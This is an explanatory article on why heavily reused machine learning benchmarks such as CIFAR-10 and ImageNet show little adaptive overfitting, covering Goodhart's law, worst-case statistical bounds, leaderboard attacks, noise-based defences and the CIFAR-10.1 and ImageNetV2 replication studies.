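# Why reused machine learning benchmarks show so little overfitting, and what that says about Goodhart's law

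## What is a benchmark, and what would overfitting to it look like?

A benchmark is a shared test on which researchers compare their models. A model is a program that has learned a task from examples, such as naming the object in a photograph. Most benchmarks use a fixed, public set of questions, and researchers have scored thousands of successive models on the best-known ones, keeping the changes that raised the score. Statistical theory gives good reason to distrust this practice, because repeatedly adjusting models to the same questions can raise their scores without making them better at the task. Starting in 2018, several groups checked for this overfitting, mostly by collecting new questions and scoring old models on them, and found far less of it than the theory allows. Their finding bears on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measurement tends to become less useful once people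 aim at it.

### Training set, test set and leaderboard

MNIST, a benchmark from 1998, is among the simplest. The task is to name the digit shown in a small grey image of handwriting. The standard version has 60,000 images in the training set and 10,000 in the test set, each with its correct answer, or label. Researchers may use the training set however they like. Typically, a learning algorithm goes through it many times, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers mostly match the labels. The researcher then runs the finished model on the test images, which the algorithm has never processed. The share it gets right is its accuracy, and a leaderboard ranks models by accuracy. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) identify the same four components in any benchmark of this kind: a prediction problem, a dataset with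 a fixed split, a metric and a public ranking.

Yann LeCun, one of the creators of MNIST, kept its leaderboard on his personal website. The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) reprints the version from February 1999. A simple linear classifier had an accuracy of 88.0%. The top entry, a combination of small neural networks called "boosted LeNet-4", had 99.3%, and two other methods had 99.2%. On 10,000 images, boosted LeNet-4 got about ten more right than either of them.

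### A proxy twice over

People already know the answers for those 10,000 digits, so nobody needs a program to read them. As Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) point out in *Are We Learning Yet?*, researchers want good performance on similar data. The usual measure of this is population accuracy, the accuracy a model would have on unlimited new examples from the distribution that produced the test set. The distribution is the whole process that determined which images appeared and how often. Test accuracy estimates population accuracy as an opinion poll estimates an election result.

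According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the estimate is sound only if the test examples are independent draws from one distribution, there are enough of them, and the model is independent of them. Reuse breaks the last condition, because a researcher who has seen earlier test scores builds the next model partly in response to them.

Population accuracy is itself an imperfect stand-in for usefulness, which is a separate problem from overfitting. In ImageNet, the most influential benchmark in computer vision, models sort photographs into 1,000 classes, about 120 of them dog breeds. A model can gain population accuracy by getting better at telling spaniels apart, which is of little use to someone sorting holiday pictures. Each image also has only one label, but Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an estimate that about 20% of the images have several plausible ones. The ImageNet competition tried to reduce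 this problem by allowing five guesses per image. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of a photograph of a miniature schnauzer on a street. The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" count as correct, while a list with two other kinds of schnauzer and a street sign counts as an error.

Misspecification error is the part of the difference between proxy and goal that remains however large the test set is. A benchmark could be free of overfitting and still measure the wrong thing, so studying this error requires different evidence from that on test-set reuse.

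### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Around 1970, economists in Britain were asking whether the quantity of money in circulation could predict output and prices. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), early work by the economist Charles Goodhart and his co-author Crockett suggested a fairly stable relationship. British experience with monetary management then led Goodhart to conclude, in work published in 1975, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. Most people now know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's shorter version, in which a measure stops being a good one as soon as people make it their target. The law is a standard complaint against benchmarks, and Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) includes it among the critics' main arguments.

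Both wordings leave open how bad the outcome is. In the weak form of the law, the proxy overstates the gain. For example, test accuracy might climb from 97% to 99% while population accuracy climbs only from 97% to 98%. In the strong form, further optimization of the proxy makes the goal worse, so that population accuracy falls to 96% while the test score still rises. Repeatedly choosing the model with the higher test score therefore works fairly well under the weak form but does harm under the strong one.

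*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) writes the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy. It uses "weak" only for the case where pushing the measure further no longer helps the goal, which is the extreme case of the weak form defined above. It also treats overfitting as an instance of the law, with accuracy on a finite sample as the measure and accuracy on unseen data as the goal.

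### Two kinds of overfitting

People mostly use "overfitting" to mean overfitting to the training set, and test sets exist to detect it. A program that stored all 60,000 training digits and looked up the answers would score 100% on those digits and about 10% on any others, the same as random guessing.

Adaptive overfitting is overfitting to the test set through the researcher's decisions. Suppose a researcher trains a digit reader and measures 98.9% accuracy on the test set. The researcher then changes the learning rate, which controls how far the algorithm moves the parameters at each step, measures 99.0%, and keeps the change. The algorithm still hasn't trained on any test images, but the researcher's choice depended on the test labels, and the ten extra correct answers may have been luck. After a few hundred such choices, the model may do somewhat better on these 10,000 images than on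 digits in general.

For example, a model with a population accuracy of 90% will typically score within about 0.3 percentage points of that on 10,000 random images. If a researcher trains 100 variants, each with a population accuracy of 90% and unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 90.75% on average. The extra 0.75 points come entirely from picking the highest score. Real variants share many of their mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but a researcher who combined the variants that happened to score well could inflate the score much further.

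Richard Duda and Peter Hart raised this worry in a 1973 textbook, which Hardt and Recht quote. They distinguished the familiar error of "testing on the training data" from a less obvious one, "training on the testing data", which "often escapes attention until new test samples are obtained".

### Three gaps between an old score and a new one

New test samples, then, are the natural check. Researchers collect a second test set as nearly as possible in the way the first was collected, and score the existing models on it. If accuracy drops, though, overfitting is only one possible cause. Write $A$ for accuracy on a test set and $P$ for population accuracy. For any one model,

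$$A_{\text{old}} - A_{\text{new}} = (A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}) + (P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}) + (P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}).$$

The identity holds because the two $P$ terms cancel. To interpret their own replication, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues introduced it, in terms of error rates, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

- **Adaptivity gap**, $A_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{old}}$: how far the reused test set flatters the model. It includes some ordinary luck, because even a model that nobody tuned on the test set would not match its population accuracy exactly.
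- **Distribution gap**, $P_{\text{old}} - P_{\text{new}}$: the change in population accuracy because the new images come from a slightly different distribution, with more awkward poses, for instance.
- **Sampling error**, $P_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{new}}$: the luck of the draw in the new test set, which played no part in the choice of model.

Suppose a hypothetical model scores 92.0% on the old test set and 86.6% on the new one, a drop of 5.4 points. If its population accuracy is 91.0% on the old distribution and 87.0% on the new, the drop consists of 1.0 point of adaptivity gap, 4.0 points of distribution gap and 0.4 points of sampling error. If its population accuracy on the old distribution is instead 87.5%, the split is 4.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The measured scores are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether the drop comes mostly from harder images, as in the first case, or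 from false progress on the old test set, as in the second.

Sampling error is the easiest of the three gaps to estimate, because its likely size can be calculated from the number of images. Recht and colleagues calculate that with 10,000 images, a 95% confidence interval extends at most about one point either way, so chance alone could not produce a drop of 5.4 points. The other two gaps are harder to estimate because nobody has an exact description of either distribution, and results from a single model are not enough to separate the two gaps.

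One way to remove the distribution gap is to split a single test set at random. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, does this for each competition. Contestants see their scores on the first part, the public leaderboard, while the competition runs, and their scores on the hidden second part, the private leaderboard, decide the winner. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that the difference between a model's two scores therefore approximates the adaptivity gap. Recht and colleagues knew of no such hidden part for ImageNet or for CIFAR-10, a popular set of tiny pictures in ten classes.

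### The signatures of adaptive overfitting

The alternative is to compare many models from different years. Later models come after more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so we would expect them to have a larger adaptivity gap. The table adds two earlier models and two possible histories to the invented example.

| Model | Old test set | New test set, if adaptive overfitting dominates | New test set, if harder images dominate |
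|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 84.0% | 83.0% | 76.2% |
| Middle | 88.0% | 86.2% | 81.5% |
| Latest | 92.0% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

Both histories end with the same pair of scores for the latest model. In the first, old-test accuracy keeps rising while new-test accuracy levels off, so the last four points gained on the old test come with only 0.4 points on fresh images. On a scatter plot with old accuracy on the horizontal axis and new accuracy on the vertical, later models move to the right but barely rise. In the second history, every model scores lower on the new test than on the old one, but each gain on the old test comes with an equal gain on the new one.

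Recht and colleagues also allow for an extreme case in which population accuracy falls as test scores rise. That would be a strong Goodhart effect within the benchmark. If population accuracy only levelled off, the effect would be at the limit of the weak form.

The other sign of overfitting is a change in how models rank. If one team tuned hard against the test set and another hardly at all, the first team's model may lead on the old images and trail on the new ones. Two models could easily change places on a fresh sample by chance if one classified only ten more MNIST digits correctly than the other, so a swap is stronger evidence of overfitting when the models' scores on the old test set were clearly different.

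Neither sign is conclusive. A change of distribution can also reorder models, or flatten the curve, if the newer models happen to do badly on the new kind of image. Recht and colleagues concede that adaptivity might lower every model's score by roughly the same number of points, which would leave the ranking and the slope unchanged. A replication whose data differed in distribution from the original could not detect such a loss.

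### How heavily researchers reuse test sets

A widely used statistics textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman advises researchers to keep the test set in a "vault" and bring it out only at the end of the analysis. Early practice was the opposite. In the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA began judging its speech recognition projects by scores on shared datasets. Hardt and Recht quote a recollection that researchers who had at first objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

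Public test sets made reusing test data routine. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes a field in which most papers justify a new technique mainly by its results on a few key benchmarks. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, cites a count of more than 15,000 published papers with CIFAR-10 results. That count excludes unpublished engineering work and the many evaluations behind each paper. If each paper involved 100 evaluations, which is only a guess, the published work alone would account for 1.5 million evaluations on the same 10,000 test images.

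CIFAR-10 was probably used this way the most because it is small. Model builders often tried new designs on it and moved only the promising ones to ImageNet, where each experiment took far more computing power. Recht and colleagues therefore saw reason to expect more adaptive overfitting on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, a second prediction that their replication could test.

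## How much could a reused test set mislead in the worst case?

The answer depends on whether researchers choose their models before or after seeing test scores. Suppose a thousand researchers each chose a model before anyone had seen a score, then tested it once on the same 10,000 images. All thousand scores would very probably lie within 2.3 percentage points of the models' population accuracies. If a single researcher instead uses earlier scores to build the next model, 400 scores are enough to inflate measured accuracy by six percentage points on a two-class task. About 10,000 are enough to produce a perfect score from a model that does no better than chance on new images.

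### Models chosen in advance

Take one model that a researcher chose without looking at the test set. Each of the $n$ test images is an independent draw, which the model gets right with probability $P$. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent draws, limits how often the test accuracy $A$ lands far from $P$:

$$\Pr(|A - P| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

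With 10,000 images, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by more than two percentage points is at most about 1 in 1,500. The chance that it is off by more than three points is at most about 1 in 33 million.

Because the chance falls so steeply, testing many models costs little. The chance that at least one of $k$ models misses by more than $\varepsilon$ can't exceed the sum of their separate chances, a rule that statisticians call the union bound. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, combine the two results, which gives at most $2ke^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$, the risk of a miss that we are willing to accept, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

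$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The number of models appears only inside a logarithm. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for 1,000,000. It holds even if a researcher tests a million models and reports only the best one, provided that all million were fixed before testing began.

### When later models depend on earlier scores

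The proof assumes that the list of models doesn't depend on which images ended up in the test set. A researcher who reacts to scores breaks this assumption. Suppose the researcher scores two models and builds a third from whichever did better. The third could have been either of two models, depending partly on luck in the test set, so counting it as a single entry in the sum is a mistake.

Hardt and Recht correct the count by drawing a tree of everything the researcher might do. The first model is the root. Its score on $n$ images can take $n+1$ values, from none right to all right, and the researcher might respond to each with a different second model. Each of those has $n+1$ possible scores too, and so on, so $k$ rounds involve at most $(n+1)^k$ possible models. The tree depends on how the researcher would react to each score but not on the scores that actually occur. The union bound therefore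 holds for the whole tree, and putting $(n+1)^k$ in place of $k$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{k\ln(n+1) + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The logarithm no longer helps, because the number of possible models is itself exponential in $k$. With 10,000 images, the bound is already about 21 points after 100 scores. After 1,000 scores it is 68 points, which is too loose to be useful.

Apart from logarithmic factors, this bound grows as $\sqrt{k/n}$. A researcher could get about the same guarantee by splitting the test set into $k$ pieces and using each piece once. So in the worst case, testing 400 models on the same 10,000 images is hardly better than testing each model on its own 25 images.

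### A majority vote of coin tosses

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that produces errors of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so the bound is not large just because the proof is crude. The task has two classes, and the attacker knows nothing about the images.

1. Submit $k$ sets of labels, tossing a fair coin for every label.
2. Look at the scores. If a submission scored below 50%, swap all its labels, which puts it above 50%.
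3. For each image, choose the label that most of the submissions now give.

In Blum and Hardt's version, the attacker discards the low-scoring submissions. Swapping their labels instead uses all $k$ submissions and simplifies the arithmetic.

A coin-toss submission gets half the labels right on average, with a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or half a point for 10,000 images. Its average distance from 50%, in either direction, is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that, or about $0.40/\sqrt{n}$. After step 2 the distance is always upwards. On any given test image, each submission is therefore right with probability

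$$q \approx \frac{1}{2} + \frac{0.40}{\sqrt{n}},$$

which is 50.4% for 10,000 images. That is a tiny advantage, but the majority vote adds up $k$ of them. The votes on one image are independent, because the attacker tossed separate coins for each submission. The expected number of correct votes exceeds $k/2$ by $0.40k/\sqrt{n}$, while the standard deviation of that number is about $\sqrt{k}/2$. The expected lead is thus $0.80\sqrt{k/n}$ standard deviations, and the majority is right with probability $\Phi(0.80\sqrt{k/n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Near zero, $\Phi$ rises by about 0.40 per standard deviation, so for small $k/n$

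$$\text{test accuracy} \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.40 \times 0.80\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{2} + 0.32\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 400$, $\sqrt{k/n}$ is 0.2 and the score is about 56%. On new images the votes are still coin tosses, so population accuracy stays at 50% and the whole gain is an adaptivity gap. The table compares the attack with the bound for models chosen in advance, again for 10,000 images and a 5% risk. Its third column uses $\Phi$ itself because the approximation is too high for large $k$.

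| Submissions | Bound on error for models chosen in advance | Test accuracy of the majority vote | Its population accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 53.2% | 50% |
| 400 | 2.2 points | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 2.4 points | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 78.8% | 50% |

The coin-toss submissions stay within the bound in the second column, and the best of 400 typically scores only about 51.5%. Only the final vote exceeds the bound, because only it depends on the scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) makes the same observation about its own refinement of the attack. A single adaptive step at the end is enough to exceed the bound, without gradual tuning.

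Blum and Hardt also simulated the attack on a leaderboard modelled on Kaggle's, with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. As submissions accumulated, the public score became badly inflated, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%. Kaggle's rounding didn't prevent this, because the attack works whenever reported scores are accurate to within about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 labels, and Kaggle reported five decimal places.

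An attacker who has the test images but not their labels can work out the labels from the scores. Changing one label in a submission raises or lowers the score by exactly $1/n$, which reveals the correct answer for that image. About 10,000 submissions would therefore recover all 10,000 labels. Choosing the submissions more cleverly reduces that number, and Feldman and colleagues cite classical results that the number required on a two-class task grows only as $n/\log n$.

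Nobody submits thousands of random guesses by accident, but Hardt and Recht point out that the majority vote resembles ensembling, the common practice of combining several models into one. A researcher who combines the models that did best on the test set is running a milder version of the attack, using trained models instead of random guesses.

### Answering with noise

One response is to forbid adaptivity, as some sciences do when researchers register their whole analysis before they see the data. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, considers this too restrictive for most modern data analysis, where people routinely use their latest results to decide what to try next. The alternative is to let a program hold the test labels and limit how much each answer reveals about them. Research on such programs, known as adaptive data analysis, grew quickly from around 2014.

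The simplest such program adds random noise to every score. The majority-vote attack depends on knowing whether a coin-toss submission scored, for example, 49.7% or 50.3%. Noise with a standard deviation of two points mostly hides that difference, but a researcher could still tell an 85% model from a 95% one. The noise cuts each submission's advantage to about a quarter, so 400 submissions yield a test accuracy of about 51.5% instead of 56%.

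For arbitrary strategies, Feldman and colleagues give the worst-case error as roughly $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ when well-chosen noise is added to the scores, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when the scores are exact. Leaving out constants, 10,000 adaptive scores ($k$) on 10,000 images ($n$) could be off by about 10 points with noise, while exact scores would have no guarantee. With noise, the guarantee becomes meaningless only when $k$ approaches $n^2$.

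The proofs use differential privacy, a theory of how to publish statistics without exposing anyone's personal record. An algorithm is differentially private if changing any one record barely alters the probabilities of its possible outputs. If such an algorithm reports the test scores, no single image has much influence on the scores researchers see. Each image therefore has little influence on the models they build in response, however they use the scores, so those models can't fit the peculiarities of the test set very closely.

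*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a more efficient program called Thresholdout. It holds both the training set and the test set, and handles each model as follows.

1. It computes the model's accuracy on both sets and compares the difference with a threshold, to which it has added some noise.
2. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the training accuracy. The researcher could have computed that number alone, so the only news is that the two accuracies are close.
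3. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the test accuracy with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 93% on the training set and 91% on the test set, the answer would usually be 93%, which is two points too high but reveals almost nothing about the test labels. If a model scores 99% on the training set and 90% on the test set, the answer would be near 90% and would use up one unit of the budget.

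The guarantee covers $m$ adaptively chosen questions, where $B$ is the budget. To keep every answer within $\tau$ of the population value, except with probability $\beta$, the test set must have on the order of

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\sqrt{B}$$

examples, leaving out constants and a smaller logarithmic factor. The fraction is what $m$ questions chosen in advance would need anyway, so adaptivity costs only the factor $\sqrt{B}$. The number of questions can be exponential in $n$, as long as the number that exceed the threshold stays well below $n^2$.

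The constants in the proof would require about seven million test examples to keep 1,000 answers within five points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one, though Dwork and colleagues did not intend them for direct use. The method is also poorly suited to large neural networks. Such a network can often fit its training set almost perfectly, so it would exceed the threshold nearly every time and soon exhaust the budget.

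Dwork and colleagues tried looser settings in a simulation. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with 10,000 random attributes, and assigned the labels by coin toss, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction on both sets, kept the 500 with the strongest training correlations, and combined them into a classifier by majority vote. This method is related to the coin-toss attack but looks more innocent, because checking each attribute against the test set could seem like a precaution. The classifier scored over 63% on the test set and about 50% on fresh data.

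When the analyst had to access the test set through Thresholdout, with a threshold of four points, the false gain essentially disappeared. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes did carry some information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier, so Thresholdout had not prevented overfitting by hiding real patterns.

### The limit on any efficient method

If one-way functions exist, no efficient program with $n$ examples can guarantee accurate answers to far more than $n^2$ arbitrary adaptive questions. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them. Under this assumption, Hardt and Ullman (2014), in *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, proved a limit of about $n^3$ questions. Steinke and Ullman (2014), in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery*,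 lowered it to about $n^2$, which adding noise already achieves.

The proofs describe an analyst who knows the distribution but not which $n$ examples the program holds. The analyst's questions use fingerprinting codes, which cryptographers devised for tracing pirated films. A distributor gives each customer a slightly different copy, so that the marks in a pirated copy identify someone who leaked it. Here, accurate answers act as the pirated copy and let the analyst identify the examples behind them. Encryption prevents the program from evaluating a question on examples it does not hold.

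After identifying nearly all the examples, the analyst can ask a question on which those examples are badly unrepresentative, and the program answers it incorrectly. Hardt and Ullman's analyst needs about $n^2$ questions to identify each example, so about $n^3$ in total. Steinke and Ullman's code removes each example as soon as the analyst identifies it, which lets the analyst identify almost all of them with about $n^2$ questions in total.

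The theorems apply only to programs that must answer every question, and only when the data has many dimensions. A large enough sample of very simple data covers nearly every possible case. Blum and Hardt's Ladder, a leaderboard rule, avoids the limit by tracking only the best model so far. It gives new feedback only when a submission clearly beats the best earlier score.

The analyst in these proofs is also unrealistic, because someone who already knew the distribution could calculate a model's population accuracy directly, without a test set. The theorems show that no efficient method can guarantee protection against every possible analyst, but they don't show how much protection ordinary researchers need.

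### Permitted but not predicted

The earlier guess was that CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images had been used for 1.5 million evaluations. If researchers had fixed all those models in advance, the scores would very probably be within 3.0 points of the models' true accuracy. But researchers could react to every score, so the relevant quantity is $\sqrt{k/n}$, which is about 12, or 1,200 percentage points. A bound above 100 points excludes nothing, so as far as this theory goes, years of apparent progress could have been false.

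But the adaptive bound has to hold for every possible strategy, including coin tosses and fingerprinting codes, and it doesn't measure how likely anyone is to use a harmful one. Blum and Hardt analysed 1,785 submissions to a Kaggle competition on predicting photo quality, scored publicly on 3,600 examples. That is about one submission for every two examples, enough for a deliberate attack to do serious damage. Yet the top 50 entries did slightly worse on the public data than on the private data, the opposite of what overfitting would produce, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

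One competition proves little, but Roelofs and colleagues examined more than a hundred and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Hardt writes of benchmarks in general, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Feldman and colleagues infer that something about real practice prevents the worst case. We can't tell what it is from the bounds, because they hold however researchers behave.

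## What happened when researchers rebuilt the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets?

Recht and colleagues collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, and ran existing models on them. Every model scored lower on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But the models stayed in almost the same order, and the newest ones still scored highest. The researchers concluded that their images were slightly harder than the originals and that adaptive overfitting was an unlikely cause of the drop. A later reanalysis traced most of the ImageNet drop to a statistical bias in how the researchers had chosen the new images.

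### Collecting the images

CIFAR-10's images come from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails that a separate group of researchers had gathered by entering some 75,000 nouns into search engines. Paid students picked out clear images of ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, and the researchers who built CIFAR-10 checked their choices. Many suitable thumbnails remained unused, so the researchers who rebuilt the test set could draw on the same collection.

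The mix of search terms matters. The most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would have been a different test. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its search term, took the 25 most common terms in each class, and sampled new images in the same proportions. One of them took the role of the student and selected about 9,000 candidates, looking at the existing CIFAR-10 images for each term before choosing new ones. Another took the role of the researcher and removed unclear images. After also removing near-duplicates of the old images, they kept 2,000, now known as CIFAR-10.1. They ran no model on the images until the set was complete, so the models could not influence which images they chose.

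ImageNet was harder to copy. Its official test labels are secret, so most papers report accuracy on 50,000 public images called the validation set. The replicators copied the validation set because researchers had been reusing it. Nearly all of its images came from the photo site Flickr, so they searched Flickr for pictures from the year after the original data came out in July 2012. If a class had too few pictures, they added some from a second year. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on a model trained on ImageNet. The search produced 208,145 candidates, many of them useless.

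Like the ImageNet team, the researchers hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a grid of 48 images with the definition of a class and ticked the images that contained the object. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who ticked it is its selection frequency. The researchers also included original validation images in every grid to measure how often the same workers ticked them.

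Selection frequencies vary a lot between classes. Workers nearly always selected African elephants, but many confused "nail", the fastener, with fingernails. The replicators therefore matched the frequencies class by class. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish images had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish images would come from that range. Finally, they reviewed every image by hand, replacing bad ones over 33 rounds. In one round, about half of the great white sharks were statues or museum models. The review raised the accuracy of a standard network by about four points, so it can't have caused the drop. The finished set is called ImageNetV2.

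### Lower scores in almost the same order

Recht and colleagues tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet. Most were convolutional networks, the type of neural network that dominated image recognition in the 2010s. The researchers included a few older methods for comparison, random features on CIFAR-10 and Fisher vectors on ImageNet. The table shows some of the models, with each one's rank among all the models tested.

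| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Drop (points) | Old rank → new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 4.1 | 6 → 5 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 | 16 → 14 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 | 23 → 24 |
| Random features (weakest version) | 83.3% | 67.9% | 15.4 | 34 → 34 |
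| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| NASNet (large) | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 → 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |
| Fisher vectors (weakest version) | 21.2% | 15.0% | 6.2 | 67 → 67 |

No CIFAR-10 model moved more than four places, and the top four and bottom five kept their exact positions. On ImageNet the largest move was five places. The top four ImageNet models changed order, but their new accuracies were all between 72.1% and 72.2%, far too close to tell apart with 10,000 images.

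Even small improvements tended to carry over to the new test set. According to *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, one Shake-Shake network gained only 0.12 points on the old test set, little enough to be luck, when trained with Cutout, which blanks out patches of the training images. The same change gained about 1.5 points on the new images.

When the replicators plotted new accuracy against old, the neural networks lay close to a straight line. For CIFAR-10, where the fit also covers random features, it was

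$$\text{new} = 1.69 \times \text{old} - 72.7,$$

and for the ImageNet networks

$$\text{new} = 1.11 \times \text{old} - 20.2,$$

with everything in percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals for the slopes are 1.63 to 1.76 and 1.07 to 1.19. To see what the first line implies, take a CIFAR-10 model that scores 90% on the old images. The line gives 79.4% on the new ones. A model with 95% on the old images gets 87.9%. Five points of progress on the reused test set thus went with eight and a half on images that no researcher had tuned for.

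### Why the replicators blamed the images

Later models' gains on the new images didn't shrink, although they should have if adaptive overfitting had caused the drop. Between ResNet-152 and PNASNet, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on the old ImageNet test set and by 5.2 on the new one. CIFAR-10 was also affected no worse than ImageNet, even though its heavier use had given reason to expect it would be. The drops were too large to be due to chance, which left the distribution gap as the most likely explanation.

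Recht and colleagues also looked for flaws in the old CIFAR-10 test set. About 800 of its 10,000 images were near-duplicates of training images, and models got almost all of those right. If a network with 93% accuracy overall is always right on the 8% that are duplicates, its accuracy $a$ on the rest satisfies $0.93 = 0.92a + 0.08$, so $a$ is about 92.4%. The duplicates therefore explain about 0.6 points of the roughly eight-point drop. Retuning one network's settings for the new images recovered only half a point.

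The researchers had more direct evidence for ImageNet, because they built two more test sets from the same pool of candidate images. For both, they preferred images that the workers had selected often.

| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy (one guess) | Change in accuracy (five guesses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the old images' frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
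| Sample from images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Take the most frequently ticked images | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, but average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. That difference is as large as the spread between the weakest and strongest networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and two small networks built to match it. So a modest change in how people filter images can produce a drop of the observed size without any adaptive overfitting.

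Selection frequency doesn't easily explain the drop in the first row, though. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images. By this measure it should have been slightly easier, but models still scored 11.8 points lower on it.

### How noisy votes made ImageNetV2 harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching had failed because ten workers give only a rough measurement of an image's selection frequency. They compare it to matching two piles of coins, one of coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. If you flip every coin ten times and keep the fair coins that land heads each time, you will keep about one in a thousand. These look the same as the rigged coins, but on the next ten flips they will land heads only about half the time.

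Most of the Flickr candidates were less recognizable than the images in ImageNet, which had already passed a filter. A candidate ticked by seven out of ten workers was therefore more likely to be a mediocre image whose score was too high by chance than an excellent one whose score was too low. For an original ImageNet image with the same score, the opposite was true, so matching the two by score tended to put a less recognizable image in the new test set, even though the votes were unbiased.

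Engstrom and colleagues work out a simple case. Let $n$ be the number of workers per image, and let the true selection frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves between 0 and 1. The candidate pool has parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the old test set has the slightly better $\alpha+1$ and $\beta$. Matching on the noisy votes then gives a new test set with the distribution

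$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\text{pool}}.$$

In effect, some of the new images come from the unfiltered pool. With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, these make up 4/14, or 29%, of the new set. The average true frequency is 0.60 in the old set and 0.50 in the pool, so the new set averages 0.57 instead of the intended 0.60. With 40 workers, the pool's share falls to 9%, and it approaches zero as the number of workers grows.

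The original votes can't be used to detect this bias, because they made the images look matched in the first place. Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new votes, mixing old and new images together and showing each image to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. The new images had appeared to score two points higher in the first study, but now scored 4.5 points lower. Both figures are higher than in the first study, probably because Engstrom and colleagues hired workers with better records and put more good images in the grids. But the workers couldn't tell which images were old, so these changes should have affected both sets about equally.

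The bias also appears in the replicators' own data. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 points to 14, as expected if noise is the cause. When they matched on five votes and used the held-back votes to measure selection frequency again, the chosen images scored two to three points lower.

They then estimated how models would have scored on ImageNetV2 if its true selection frequencies had matched the original's. Reweighting the images by the new votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 votes contain some noise, so 5.7 is still too high. A standard statistical correction for the remaining bias brought the drop to 4.6, and a fitted model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, give or take 1.5. By the last estimate, the bias explains about 8 of the 11.7 points.

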